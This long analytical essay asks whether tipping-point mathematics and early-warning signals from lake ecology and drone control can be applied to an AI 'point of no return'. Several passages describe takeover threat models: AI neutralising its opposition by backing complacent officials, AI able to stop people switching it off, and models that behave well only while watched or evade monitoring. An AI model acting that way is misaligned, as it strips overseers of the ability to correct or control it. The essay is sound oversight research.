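# Candidate state variables and control parameters for an AI point of no return

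## Tipping points and the idea of an AI point of no return

A tipping point is the level of some slowly changing condition at which a system shifts, often abruptly, from one way of behaving to another. Ecologists and climate scientists study tipping points in lakes, forests and ocean currents, and for about twenty years they have looked for statistical signs that a system is approaching one. People who work on AI risk have a related idea, the point of no return. It is the time after which people can no longer significantly reduce that risk, and it may come well before any visible takeover.

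If people lost control over AI in the way that a lake loses its clear water, measurements taken beforehand might give some warning. But the methods that work on lakes require two quantities that are easy to identify for a lake and not for AI. One is a control parameter, an external condition that changes slowly and determines which states of the system are stable. (The term has nothing to do with controlling an AI.) The other is a state variable, which describes the system's present condition and tends to return to its usual level after a disturbance.

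### A lake that turns murky

Shallow lakes are the textbook case, and *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) gives the standard account. Most of these lakes start out clear, with thick underwater vegetation. Human activity then adds nutrients, mainly phosphorus. The water hardly changes for a long time, but once nutrients pass a critical level, it quickly turns murky and most of the plants disappear. The nutrient level is the control parameter, and the water's turbidity, or murkiness, is the state variable.

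The lake changes abruptly because its clear and murky states each sustain themselves. In clear water, light reaches the plants, which take up nutrients, hold down the mud and shelter the water fleas that graze on algae. Once the plants have gone, fish eat the water fleas and stir up the bottom while looking for food, so the water stays murky and no plants can grow. At intermediate nutrient levels, a lake can therefore stay either clear or murky. Having two stable states under the same conditions is called bistability.

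Each stable state has a basin of attraction, the set of starting conditions from which the lake settles into that state. The usual picture is a ball in a landscape with two valleys. The ball rolls back after a small push, but rolls into the other valley if it is pushed over the ridge. Scheffer and colleagues use the word resilience for the width of the valley, meaning the largest shock that the state can survive. Other researchers measure resilience by how fast the ball comes back.

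Rising nutrients change the landscape itself. The clear state's valley narrows and the ridge moves towards the valley floor, until the two meet and both vanish. This is a fold bifurcation, and a lake that reaches it shifts to the murky state. Reducing nutrients to just below the fold does not restore the clear state, because the lake is now in the other valley, which still exists. Managers have to keep cutting nutrients until the murky state vanishes at its own fold. This need to push the control parameter back past the original threshold is called hysteresis. Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands lost its plants in the late 1960s and early 1970s as phosphorus rose, and they came back only when phosphorus was much lower than it had been when they collapsed.

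A small model puts numbers on this. Scheffer and colleagues write the change in turbidity x over time as

dx/dt = a − bx + r·f(x), with f(x) = xᵖ/(xᵖ + hᵖ).

Here a is the nutrient input from outside, b is the rate at which the lake loses nutrients, and r is the strength of internal recycling, which switches on steeply once x passes the level h. Two stable states can exist only if the steepest slope of r·f(x) is greater than b. With the illustrative values b = r = h = 1 and p = 8, the clear state survives as a rises until a reaches about 0.66, when x jumps from 0.77 to 1.64. If a then falls, the lake stays murky until a reaches about 0.39. Between those two values of a, whether the lake is clear depends on its previous state as well as the nutrient input.

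### The fold equation and slow recovery

Near a fold, very different systems obey the same short equation once someone has chosen suitable units:

dx/dt = m − x².

The control parameter m measures how far away the fold is, and x is now a state variable for which higher is better, such as the clarity of the water. For positive m there are two resting points. The one at x = √m is stable. The one at x = −√m is unstable and marks the edge of the basin: from anywhere above it x climbs or sinks to √m, and from anywhere below it x runs away downwards. At m = 0 the two points merge. Below zero there is no resting point left. (The equation describes only the neighbourhood of the fold, so the second stable state, the one that catches a real lake, is not in it.)

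If a small disturbance moves the system to x = √m + u, the deviation u follows du/dt = −2√m·u − u². For small u the last term hardly matters, so the deviation shrinks exponentially at the rate k = 2√m, called the recovery rate. The return time, 1/k, is the time a deviation takes to shrink to about 37% of its original size. When m falls from 1 to 0.01, the return time rises from 0.5 to 5. The fall of k towards zero is called critical slowing down.

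Observing slow recovery directly requires a clean disturbance and a known resting level, and in practice both are often missing. Slow recovery can also be detected from a system's response to random noise. If small random shocks of strength s hit the system continually, the variance of x around its resting level is s²/(2k), where k is the recovery rate, and the correlation between readings taken one time unit apart is e⁻ᵏ. Slower recovery means a smaller k, so x varies more and each reading is more like the last.

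| m | Stable state √m | Recovery rate k | Return time 1/k | Variance | Correlation of successive readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 s² | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 s² | 0.37 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.25 s² | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 | 2.5 s² | 0.82 |

The variance grows tenfold from the top row to the bottom row. The warning also comes late, because k depends on the square root of m, so the system has already covered three quarters of the distance to the fold by the time the recovery rate has halved.

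Noise can cause the jump as well as reveal the slowing. As m falls from 1 to 0.01, the distance from the stable state to the edge of the basin, 2√m, shrinks tenfold, while the typical size of the fluctuations roughly triples. With s = 0.05, the edge is about 80 standard deviations away at m = 1 and only about 2.5 away at m = 0.01. A real system will usually jump before it reaches the fold.

### What the warning depends on

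The arithmetic holds under three conditions. The control parameter must approach the fold slowly compared with the return time, so that x can settle at each value of m. The noise must be small, or the u² term can no longer be ignored and the formulas for variance and correlation fail. The record must also be long, and increasingly so near the fold, because successive readings become more correlated. A hundred readings with a correlation of 0.82 estimate the average about as precisely as ten independent ones. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, note that even the best satellite records of ecosystems cover only about fifty years.

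Large shocks and fast change can tip a system without this warning. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single large disturbance can push a system out of its basin while the control parameter stays constant. A parameter can also change so quickly that the basin shifts before the system can follow, leaving the system outside it. In a tipping cascade, a shock from a neighbouring system that has just tipped can also arrive without this warning.

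False alarms are also possible, because recovery slows before some smooth, reversible changes too. Slowing alone therefore does not establish that a jump is coming, let alone a permanent one. Variance is a weaker signal than correlation because it also rises when outside shocks get bigger, so researchers prefer to see both rise together.

Dakos and colleagues found 229 papers that had applied warning signals to real systems, of which 67.8% reported success and 3.4% reported failure. They urge caution about the success rate. Most of the studies looked back at systems already known to have tipped, many used simple or laboratory systems, and journals prefer positive results. A success rate based on known collapses also gives little idea of how often the signals would appear in systems that were not about to tip, which is what someone monitoring a new system would most want to know.

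### Kokotajlo's definition and its critics

The idea of an AI point of no return developed separately from this mathematics, in arguments about how much time is left. Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argued that planners should care about "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". That day may come years before the obvious event that forecasts of AI takeover tend to picture, when AI systems take political control of the world. Someone choosing a career that takes ten years to have an effect needs to know when the effort would stop mattering. Kokotajlo credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the same idea about existential risk in general, that people should focus on the time when they can still act.

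Three scenarios illustrate the gap between the two dates. In each, the point of no return arrives before an AI rules anything. In the first, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it (make it pursue what its makers intend), and rival developers are about to build and release their own. In the second, many weak and narrow AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown, while capabilities improve much faster than safety techniques. In the third, AI is good at persuasion and little else, and public debate has become so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously.

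Two months later Kokotajlo added more scenarios, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, to show that the point of no return could pass before AI had visibly sped up the world economy. An AI might only need to neutralise its opposition, for example by supporting officials who already believe that existing safeguards are enough. Kokotajlo draws a parallel with European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and people elsewhere could do little to change the course of events, but world output did not rise above its ancient trend until around 1850. Kokotajlo calls the analogy far from perfect, but it does illustrate that people can lose their ability to change course before GDP, the most familiar public statistic, shows anything unusual.

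In the replies to *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* on LessWrong, one reviewer objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a set of possible interventions. If a net can hold only so much force, the moment when it becomes too late to catch a falling ball depends on the strength of the net, so nobody can work out that moment first and then use it to choose a net. The reviewer also doubted that any single date exists, because people lose influence over the future gradually. They lost some when OpenAI was founded and some, arguably, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything in 1960 to work on the problem.

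Kokotajlo accepted much of this. In the original post, Kokotajlo had already allowed that influence might be lost over several years, and the later post refers to an extended period instead of a day. Kokotajlo told the reviewer that the definition is relative to a particular "we" and the influence that group has now, so influence lost in 1960 does not count, and the point of no return is when the group loses most of what remains.

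The reviewer seems right about both the date and the net, but arguments about definitions can't settle whether the loss of human influence over AI is even or steep. The reviewer remarked that a clearly identifiable point of no return would be a surprising fact that needs a deeper explanation. A fold bifurcation would be one such explanation. If human influence sustains itself above some level and undermines itself below it, a long, gradual decline could end in a short, steep one. Without such feedback, influence just declines, and looking for a tipping point is a mistake.

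A separate objection is political. *AI timelines and points of no return*, an essay that LessWrong readers discussed in October 2025, distinguishes a hard point of no return, when AI systems can stop people from turning them off, from a soft one, when people could still turn them off in principle but "there is not enough geopolitical will left to do so". One commenter answered that will comes and goes, and that mass unemployment, for instance, might bring anti-AI parties to power through ordinary elections. If will can return, it is unclear why losing it would count as a point of no return. The essayist replied that the soft version was meant for irreversible cases, in which institutions have become so captive that no independent will to govern is left.

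The commenter describes political will as fluctuating around its usual level and returning to it, while the essayist describes it as having crossed into a different basin of attraction, where capture now holds it. Low political will today is consistent with either account. To tell them apart, we would need to know whether the lack of will removes the means of restoring it, and the essayist asserts this more than shows it.

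### Thresholds, jumps and the way back

Much of the confusion in these exchanges comes from failing to distinguish a threshold in a parameter, a jump in a state and the loss of any way back, all of which are called "tipping points" in everyday speech. The fold equation shows how they can occur separately.

Suppose m is 0.01 and x is resting at 0.1 when m suddenly drops to −0.01. The system has crossed the threshold and no stable state is left. But x moves slowly at first and takes about 16 time units to fall to −0.1. If someone restores m to 0.01 before then, x returns to 0.1. Hastings and colleagues similarly observe that fairly quick action can still save an ecosystem that has in effect already tipped. The deadline also depends on the remedy. As with the reviewer's net, a stronger intervention can come later and still work. Raising m to 1 instead of 0.01 moves the edge of the basin to −1,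 which leaves nearly 23 time units to act.

A lake can also jump to a different state without crossing a threshold if a storm or a disease disturbs it enough, and people can sometimes reverse a jump by intervening directly. Scheffer and colleagues report whole-lake experiments in which temporarily removing most of the fish returned murky lakes to a lasting clear state, provided that nutrient levels were not too high.

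A system that passes a tipping point can sometimes return to its earlier state. *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change* (Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock, 1999) sorts lakes by how they respond when managers only reduce phosphorus input. Reversible lakes recover immediately and in proportion to the reduction. Hysteretic lakes need extreme cuts for a time. Irreversible lakes cannot recover through reduced input alone. Sediment often moves a lake towards irreversibility. Lecture slides from ICTP, the physics institute in Trieste, describe how phosphorus that builds up in the sediment weakens the clear state and strengthens the murky one. At Shagawa Lake in Minnesota, a treatment plant cut the outside supply of phosphorus by 80% in 1973. Meyers, of the Australian research agency CSIRO, records that the lake's oxygen-starved conditions had still not reversed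 by 1981 because the sediment kept releasing phosphorus.

Eight years is not permanent, and calling a change "irreversible" always implies a time scale and a list of permitted remedies. For example, a later study by Carpenter suggested that some lakes may need up to a thousand years to recover, but the University of Wisconsin–Madison's announcement, *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium*, added that substantial changes in soil management could alter the outcome.

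An AI point of no return requires this irreversibility, because Kokotajlo defines it by what people can still do, which a threshold or a jump does not determine. A country could pass some critical level of reliance on AI and back out in time, or suffer a sudden, frightening failure of oversight and repair it. Either would be serious, but people could still reduce the risk afterwards. In the scenario of the confined superhuman AI, by contrast, people have lost their options without any jump.

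This is a problem for anyone who hopes slow recovery will give warning. Suppose that phosphorus collects in the mud of the model lake, raising the recycling strength r from 1 to 1.46, while the other values stay the same. The input at which a murky lake clears again falls from 0.39 to zero, so no cut in phosphorus from outside can bring it back. The input at which a clear lake collapses falls only from 0.66 to 0.62, and the recovery rate of a clear lake with an input of 0.3 changes by less than 0.1%. Someone who monitored only that recovery rate would see a healthy lake throughout, even though cutting outside phosphorus could no longer reverse a collapse.

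## What makes a quantity worth watching

Writing down a fold equation for AI is easier than deciding what its symbols stand for. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025), the one attempt to tie such equations to catastrophic losses from AI, leaves that decision open. It lets x be some measurable feature of an AI system, such as its degree of misalignment, and lets a parameter α fluctuate randomly around a critical value. The loss is zero while α is below the critical value, but once α exceeds it, x jumps to a new level and the loss grows with x. Perrier's theorem then equates the chance of a very large loss with the chance that α crosses the critical value at all. If that were right, people could limit the risk of catastrophe by keeping a single parameter away from its critical value.

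The proof assumes that x becomes infinitely large just past the threshold, but in Perrier's own working example x starts from zero at the threshold and grows only as the square root of the overshoot. The example uses the potential V(x) = x³ − αx, which gives the height of the landscape in the ball picture, with the threshold at α = 0. For positive α there is one valley, at x = √(α/3). If the loss is x², it equals α/3, so a loss a hundred times larger requires an overshoot a hundred times larger. Extreme losses then depend on how often α goes far past the threshold, which the fold does not determine. For negative α there is no valley, so the example also lacks the safe state that the argument starts from.

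A better equation could fix this. The lake model, for instance, has a second stable state some distance away, so it produces a real jump. But no equation can determine what x and α represent. Perrier suggests that α might be the computing power or data used in training, "agenticness", or the intensity of attacks on a model's safeguards, but calls the question open and offers no data. With so many candidates, we need a way to reject some of them.

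### Fast enough to measure, with something to pull it back

Suppose the backlog of AI outputs awaiting human review has a return time of two weeks, which later doubles to four. Weekly readings would show the change, because the correlation between successive readings would rise from 0.61 to 0.78. In quarterly readings, the correlation would rise only from 0.002 to 0.04, which is too small a change to detect when twenty quarters of data can estimate a correlation only to within about 0.2. The variance would still double, but larger shocks could also cause that.

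Frequent readings are not enough if the pressure on the system changes too fast for it to settle, or if the shocks last too long. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) requires random shocks to be much briefer than the recovery time. *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals* (Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues, 2026) estimated how slowly the pressure must change. It simulated thousands of runs in which a system moved nine tenths of the way to a fold, and checked whether rising variance or correlation could distinguish these from runs with constant pressure. The signals did better than chance only if the system responded about ten times faster than the pressure changed. With a badly chosen averaging window, it had to respond about a hundred times faster.

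This requirement is hard to meet. The Amazon rainforest fails it because, by the same team's rough estimates, the forest responds one to four times more slowly than the climate is now changing. If the pressure from AI changes substantially within a year, a usable state variable has to recover within about five weeks. A backlog might recover that quickly, but professional skills and laws probably don't.

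Comparing many places at one moment can sometimes replace a long record. In simulations by Clarke and colleagues, the variance between places still gave some warning when the system responded about as slowly as the pressure on it changed, as long as the places hardly influenced one another. When fluctuations were correlated across the whole area, this signal disappeared. A snapshot of several hundred hospitals might therefore be informative if each made its own decisions, but much less so if they all relied on one AI model. The signal is also harder to interpret in irregular networks. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (2026) cites simulations in which whether the signal rose or fell depended on the system, the parameter and the network.

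A state variable also needs a force that pulls it back after a disturbance. The number of people who have ever used a chatbot has no such force, since it can only grow. A quantity that can both rise and fall may also lack one, in which case random shocks add up. Its variance then grows in proportion to time, and successive readings are almost perfectly correlated from early on. Such a record would show the signs of critical slowing down whether or not a tipping point existed. Quantities like these can still be control parameters, which don't have to return to anything. The best evidence of a restoring force is an identifiable mechanism, such as managers assigning more reviewers when a backlog grows.

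### The direction in which stability fails

Even a variable that recovers quickly can be the wrong one to watch. Take two offices that review AI outputs, and let a and b be the amounts by which their backlogs exceed the usual level. Each office works off its own excess at a rate of 1, but delays in either office hold up the other, with strength q:

da/dt = −a + q·b

db/dt = −b + q·a

Adding the two equations shows that the total, a + b, shrinks at the rate 1 − q, and subtracting them shows that the gap, a − b, shrinks at the rate 1 + q. As q approaches 1, the total recovers more and more slowly, and beyond 1 both backlogs grow without limit. The gap keeps recovering faster as q rises. If independent random shocks of strength s hit each office, the variances follow from the same formulas as before.

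| Strength of the link q | Recovery rate of the total | Recovery rate of the gap | Variance of the total | Variance of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | s² | s² |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 s² | 0.67 s² |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 10 s² | 0.53 s² |

A manager who tracked only the difference between the two offices' backlogs would think the system was getting steadier until it collapsed. One office's backlog is a better choice because it contains half of the total, but its variance grows only about fivefold, while the total's grows tenfold. The same danger exists in other systems. *Choosing observables that capture critical slowing down before tipping points* (Lohmann and Gottwald, 2025) warns that in systems with many dimensions, a variable chosen in advance may show no significant signal, and some variables show the opposite signal.

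Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen found that when a measurement mixes the weakening variable with a stable one, the variance and correlation eventually rise, but the stable part can hide the rise until very close to the tipping point. In the fold equation dx/dt = m − x², for example, suppose that an unrelated, stable quantity supplies nine tenths of the measured variance at m = 1. A clean measurement of x would show a 50% rise in variance after 56% of the distance to the fold, and the mixed measurement only after 97%. The mixed measurement can also make the fold seem farther away than it is. At m = 0.04 its variance has risen by only 40%, and anyone who took it for a clean measurement would calculate that m was still about 0.5.

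The way a system moves and the kind of shocks it receives can also strengthen or weaken the signal. In a model with inertia, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen found that the position slowed down near the fold, but the velocity did not, and its variance stayed constant. A growth rate can therefore be useless even where the level would give warning. Persistent shocks, such as a long strike, amplify the signal by making the variance climb faster, but they also make successive readings more alike, so a reliable estimate takes a longer record. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that the absence of a signal is no evidence that a tipping point is far away.

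One remedy is to use data to choose the variable. Lohmann and Gottwald propose an algorithm that estimates, from recorded behaviour, which function of the system's state relaxes most slowly, so that people can monitor that function instead of a favourite statistic. This requires detailed, simultaneous records of many variables. *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) adds that the right measurement depends on which disturbance and which kind of failure people want to anticipate. Each candidate for AI therefore needs to be paired with a specific failure. A variable that warns of overwhelmed reviewers may not help detect a model that behaves well only while someone is watching.

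### Experiments on damaged drones

Engineers have an advantage here because in many machines they built the restoring force, a controller that measures the machine's state and keeps correcting it. In *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems* (2026), van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues used quadrotors (drones with four propellers) to test whether slow recovery gives warning when damage weakens this kind of feedback.

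In these experiments, "loss of control" means that the drone becomes unstable. Typically its rotor speeds begin to oscillate violently and it shoots upwards. The term does not refer to an AI system escaping human authority, so a drone that flew smoothly to the wrong target would still count as under control.

The team cut the blade tips of one propeller at a time. Their autonomous drone could not fly stably with 30% damage, and it occasionally lost control in demanding manoeuvres with 15%. They completed 247 flights of about a minute each with 0, 10 or 15% damage. The drone hovered or followed circles and rectangles, sometimes in the wind from a large fan. They sampled the speed of each rotor 500 times a second and calculated the correlation between successive readings in a sliding window of 0.6 seconds.

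The correlation rose with the damage. The typical value for a rotor was higher on a damaged drone than on an undamaged one with a probability of 0.59 at 10% damage and 0.76 at 15%, where 0.5 would mean no difference. So the first sign came at a third of the damage that reliably makes the drone unflyable, while its flight path still looked normal. That sign was faint, and a probability of 0.59 drawn from hundreds of readings would be a poor basis for grounding one particular drone. The difference was not statistically significant when the 10% damage was to a front propeller. In wind, 10% damage was hard to tell from the effect of the gusts, but 15% was still distinguishable.

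A second drone, with the same frame but simpler software and a human pilot, could hover with 55% damage. Over 120 flights, its correlations also rose, but at higher levels of damage. The threshold depended on the controller as well as the propeller, and the correlation did not show how far away the threshold was. Van Beers and colleagues also point out that their method needs a healthy machine for comparison. If a drone is already close to instability when the record begins, it may fail before the correlation changes noticeably.

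Feedback often fails because of delay. A controller that acts on old information overcorrects in one direction, then the other, and the swings can grow. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025), the preprint of the same study, gives an example in which a slight delay and an imperfect sensor are each harmless but together make the system unstable. Checking each component separately would not reveal this instability.

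### Watching the controller

van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, offer practical advice on what to measure: the controller's output, or the response of the motors that carry out its commands. Their simulation of a pole balanced on a moving cart shows why. They strengthened the force that topples the pole from half its normal value to twice that value, and the average error in the pole's angle stayed below 0.003 radians, or about a sixth of a degree. The correlation in the force applied to the cart rose from 0.73 to 0.79 over the same range. At two and a half times the normal toppling force the correlation reached 0.83 and the error finally grew. At three times, the pole fell in 98 of 100 runs.

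Because the controller kept the pole upright, the angle gave almost no warning until late. Similarly, when people oversee AI, the number of harmful incidents may stay low because reviewers are catching more errors and working longer hours. In that case, it would be better to record their corrections and hours than the incidents. This is an analogy that the drone experiments don't test, but it gives a reason to prefer measures of effort over measures of outcome.

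Readings from quiet periods can also miss a weakness that appears under load. In the team's real flights, a drone that had lost an estimated 14.5% of one rotor's thrust looked no different from a healthy one while it hovered, but the correlation was higher when it flew figures of eight. With a loss of 21.5%, three of five figure-of-eight flights ended in a crash, and in the other two the drone repeatedly shot upwards.

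It also matters how much time a warning leaves. *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (van Beers, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded flights of four drones, including 91 losses of control. In most of these, the drone spun at up to 2,000 degrees a second until growing oscillations tipped it over. The forecasts came up to 0.9 seconds ahead, and 0.44 seconds ahead on average for one of the drones. For another drone, the method predicted all 34 failures and raised a false alarm on two of eleven normal flights. It did nearly as well when given no examples of failure, just the assumption that the correlation approaches 1. This is encouraging for AI, where a method needs to work before any catastrophe has happened.

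The version without failure data also detected all eight failures on two further drones, although its estimates of the time left were off by about three seconds on average for one of the drones. It cannot predict collisions or sudden breakages, and an alarm does not identify the cause. Whether 0.44 seconds is enough warning depends on how quickly the recipient can act. It is ample for a flight controller that makes thousands of corrections a second, but hardly enough for a human pilot to react. A government that needs two years to pass a law would need at least two years' warning.

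### Four tests for a state variable

All of these comparisons depend on a reading meaning the same thing throughout. The two damaged drones ran software that filtered the sensor data differently, so the team had to refilter and thin out one drone's readings before using the same settings for both. Otherwise, the difference in software could have been mistaken for a difference in stability.

Measures of AI and its oversight change their meaning much more often. Once reviewers use an AI assistant, an hour of review no longer covers the same work. If a company replaces the model behind a product and keeps the name, a single series of error rates will cover two different systems. Either change can alter the variance and correlation even when stability stays the same. Repeating a fixed set of tasks helps. Where the measurement has to change, the record needs a new baseline.

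A proposed state variable, unlike a control parameter, has to pass four tests:

1. People can measure it several times within its recovery time, and the pressure on it changes at least ten times more slowly than it recovers.
2. A known mechanism pulls it back towards its usual level after a disturbance.
3. It takes part in the direction in which the system loses stability, so that its own recovery slows as a named failure approaches.
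4. Its definition, the method of measurement and the load on the system stay comparable over time, or the record marks where they changed.

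## AI capability and scale of use as control parameters

A control parameter, unlike a state variable, has to change slowly and come from outside the system. AI capability is the usual candidate. Each of Kokotajlo's scenarios starts with AI that has become good enough at something, such as research, earning money or persuading people. Rising capability might also remove a stable state. Reviewers can correct an AI system only while they can recognise its mistakes, which becomes harder once the system does work they could not do themselves. Better AI also gives organisations a reason to hand over more work, which leaves reviewers more to check.

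To put capability into a fold equation, though, someone has to give it a number.

### Time horizons and a capability index

The best-known number comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which the agent should succeed with a given probability. METR sets agents a suite of mostly software tasks, estimates how long each takes a person, and fits a curve to the results:

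P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, H is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With an illustrative β of 1, each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would then have an 80% horizon of 10 hours and a 99% horizon of 24 minutes. The 50% horizon is therefore a poor guide to which tasks people can safely leave unchecked.

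*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the longest 50% horizon on METR's suite was about five hours in January 2026. By November it was about a working week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. However, a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons of the most capable models are also uncertain because the test suite has few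 long tasks. In early 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model had nearly saturated the suite.

Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor can require very different gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Horizons measured on test tasks also seem far too long for everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that METR-style estimates at 80% success are 33 times the horizon that OpenAI reports for its own internal work, and 41 times Google's.

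The Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI is a broader measure that combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI). It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and predicts the model's score from the gap C − D. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, models don't all have to take the same tests, so harder benchmarks can replace old ones that models have maxed out. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived.

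Models with similar scores on the index can differ widely in how well they do useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own research and graded the results by hand against the standard expected of employees. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, though the two score about the same at the top of the index. One employer's tasks are a small sample, but a gap that large would matter a great deal to anyone correcting the work. None of the six models met the standard on any task, and they tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for first attempts and miss the key findings.

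Lewis (2026) makes the more basic objection in *General capability* that no existing measure of capability is an interval scale, on which each additional unit means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. If a fold occurs at a critical value of capability, relabelling the axis does not remove that value, and a measure that only ranks models correctly will still place them below or above it. But the ranking cannot show how far models are from the threshold or how fast they are approaching it.

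### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that doesn't depend on a set of tasks. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text that it has not seen. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, then over N tokens

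loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were always choosing among eight equally likely tokens. It could compress the text to three bits per token, because 2³ = 8. Lower perplexity is better, but it has some unknown floor because no model can predict text perfectly.

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from this training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's perplexity figures and suggested that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, which they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

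Eight days later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and proof of sufficient safeguards before AI passes each limit. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as adding that the limits could rise with confidence in safety measures and with human capabilities. The parameter is therefore a ratio of AI to human ability, which could also rise if people became less capable. A limit that moves only after developers show safeguards still constrains them, although the proposal depends heavily on who judges the safeguards. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, is therefore too quick to read the proposal as a fancy way of setting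 no limits at all.

The main problem with using perplexity as the control parameter is that it can miss large gains in capability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that OpenAI's own perplexity curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and then rapid improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. During the flat stretch the models became far more capable, mostly through reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for solving problems. Perplexity would have shown almost constant pressure in those years.

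In his December 4 reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but named three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. One is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan compared OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's composite capability measure. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

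Kaplan's second objection is that developers could worsen a model's perplexity without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe an extreme case in which a very capable model never uses the letter Z. It gives probability zero to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite. An auditor would notice that, but subtler tricks might go unnoticed. Innocent design choices can also distort perplexity. If a developer split every token into two, a perplexity of 8 would become 2.8 with no change in how well the model predicted the text as a whole. Measuring loss per character on a shared body of text would remove this distortion, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble that text.

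The third drawback is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网 reports Anthropic's evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among models whose weights anyone can download, scores on Epoch's index at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress.

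Larsen and colleagues support a cap anyway, because even a temporary delay gives people more time. Their larger worry is that researchers would keep finding better training methods without using them, and capability could jump most of the way back to its old trend when a company broke the limit or everyone relaxed it. Measurements of the current input would miss these unused methods, just as they miss phosphorus stored in a lake's sediment. Besides loss, Kaplan would track capability after all training is complete, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The first of these is the natural replacement for perplexity as a control parameter, since people supervise finished models.

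### How much AI, and for what

The amount of AI in use is a second candidate control parameter, because two countries with the same models can be under very different pressure if one runs a thousand times as many agents. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown by a factor of 4.6 in the year to mid-2026. That is equivalent to doubling about every five and a half months.

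Amounts avoid much of Lewis's objection because they have a true zero, and doubling the number of outputs means the same thing from any starting point. But capacity is only an upper limit on use, and it combines the number of chips with their efficiency. Much of the estimate is due to newer chips, and Epoch AI expects the growth to slow. For oversight, a better series would count the outputs that people act on, but companies would have to supply that data.

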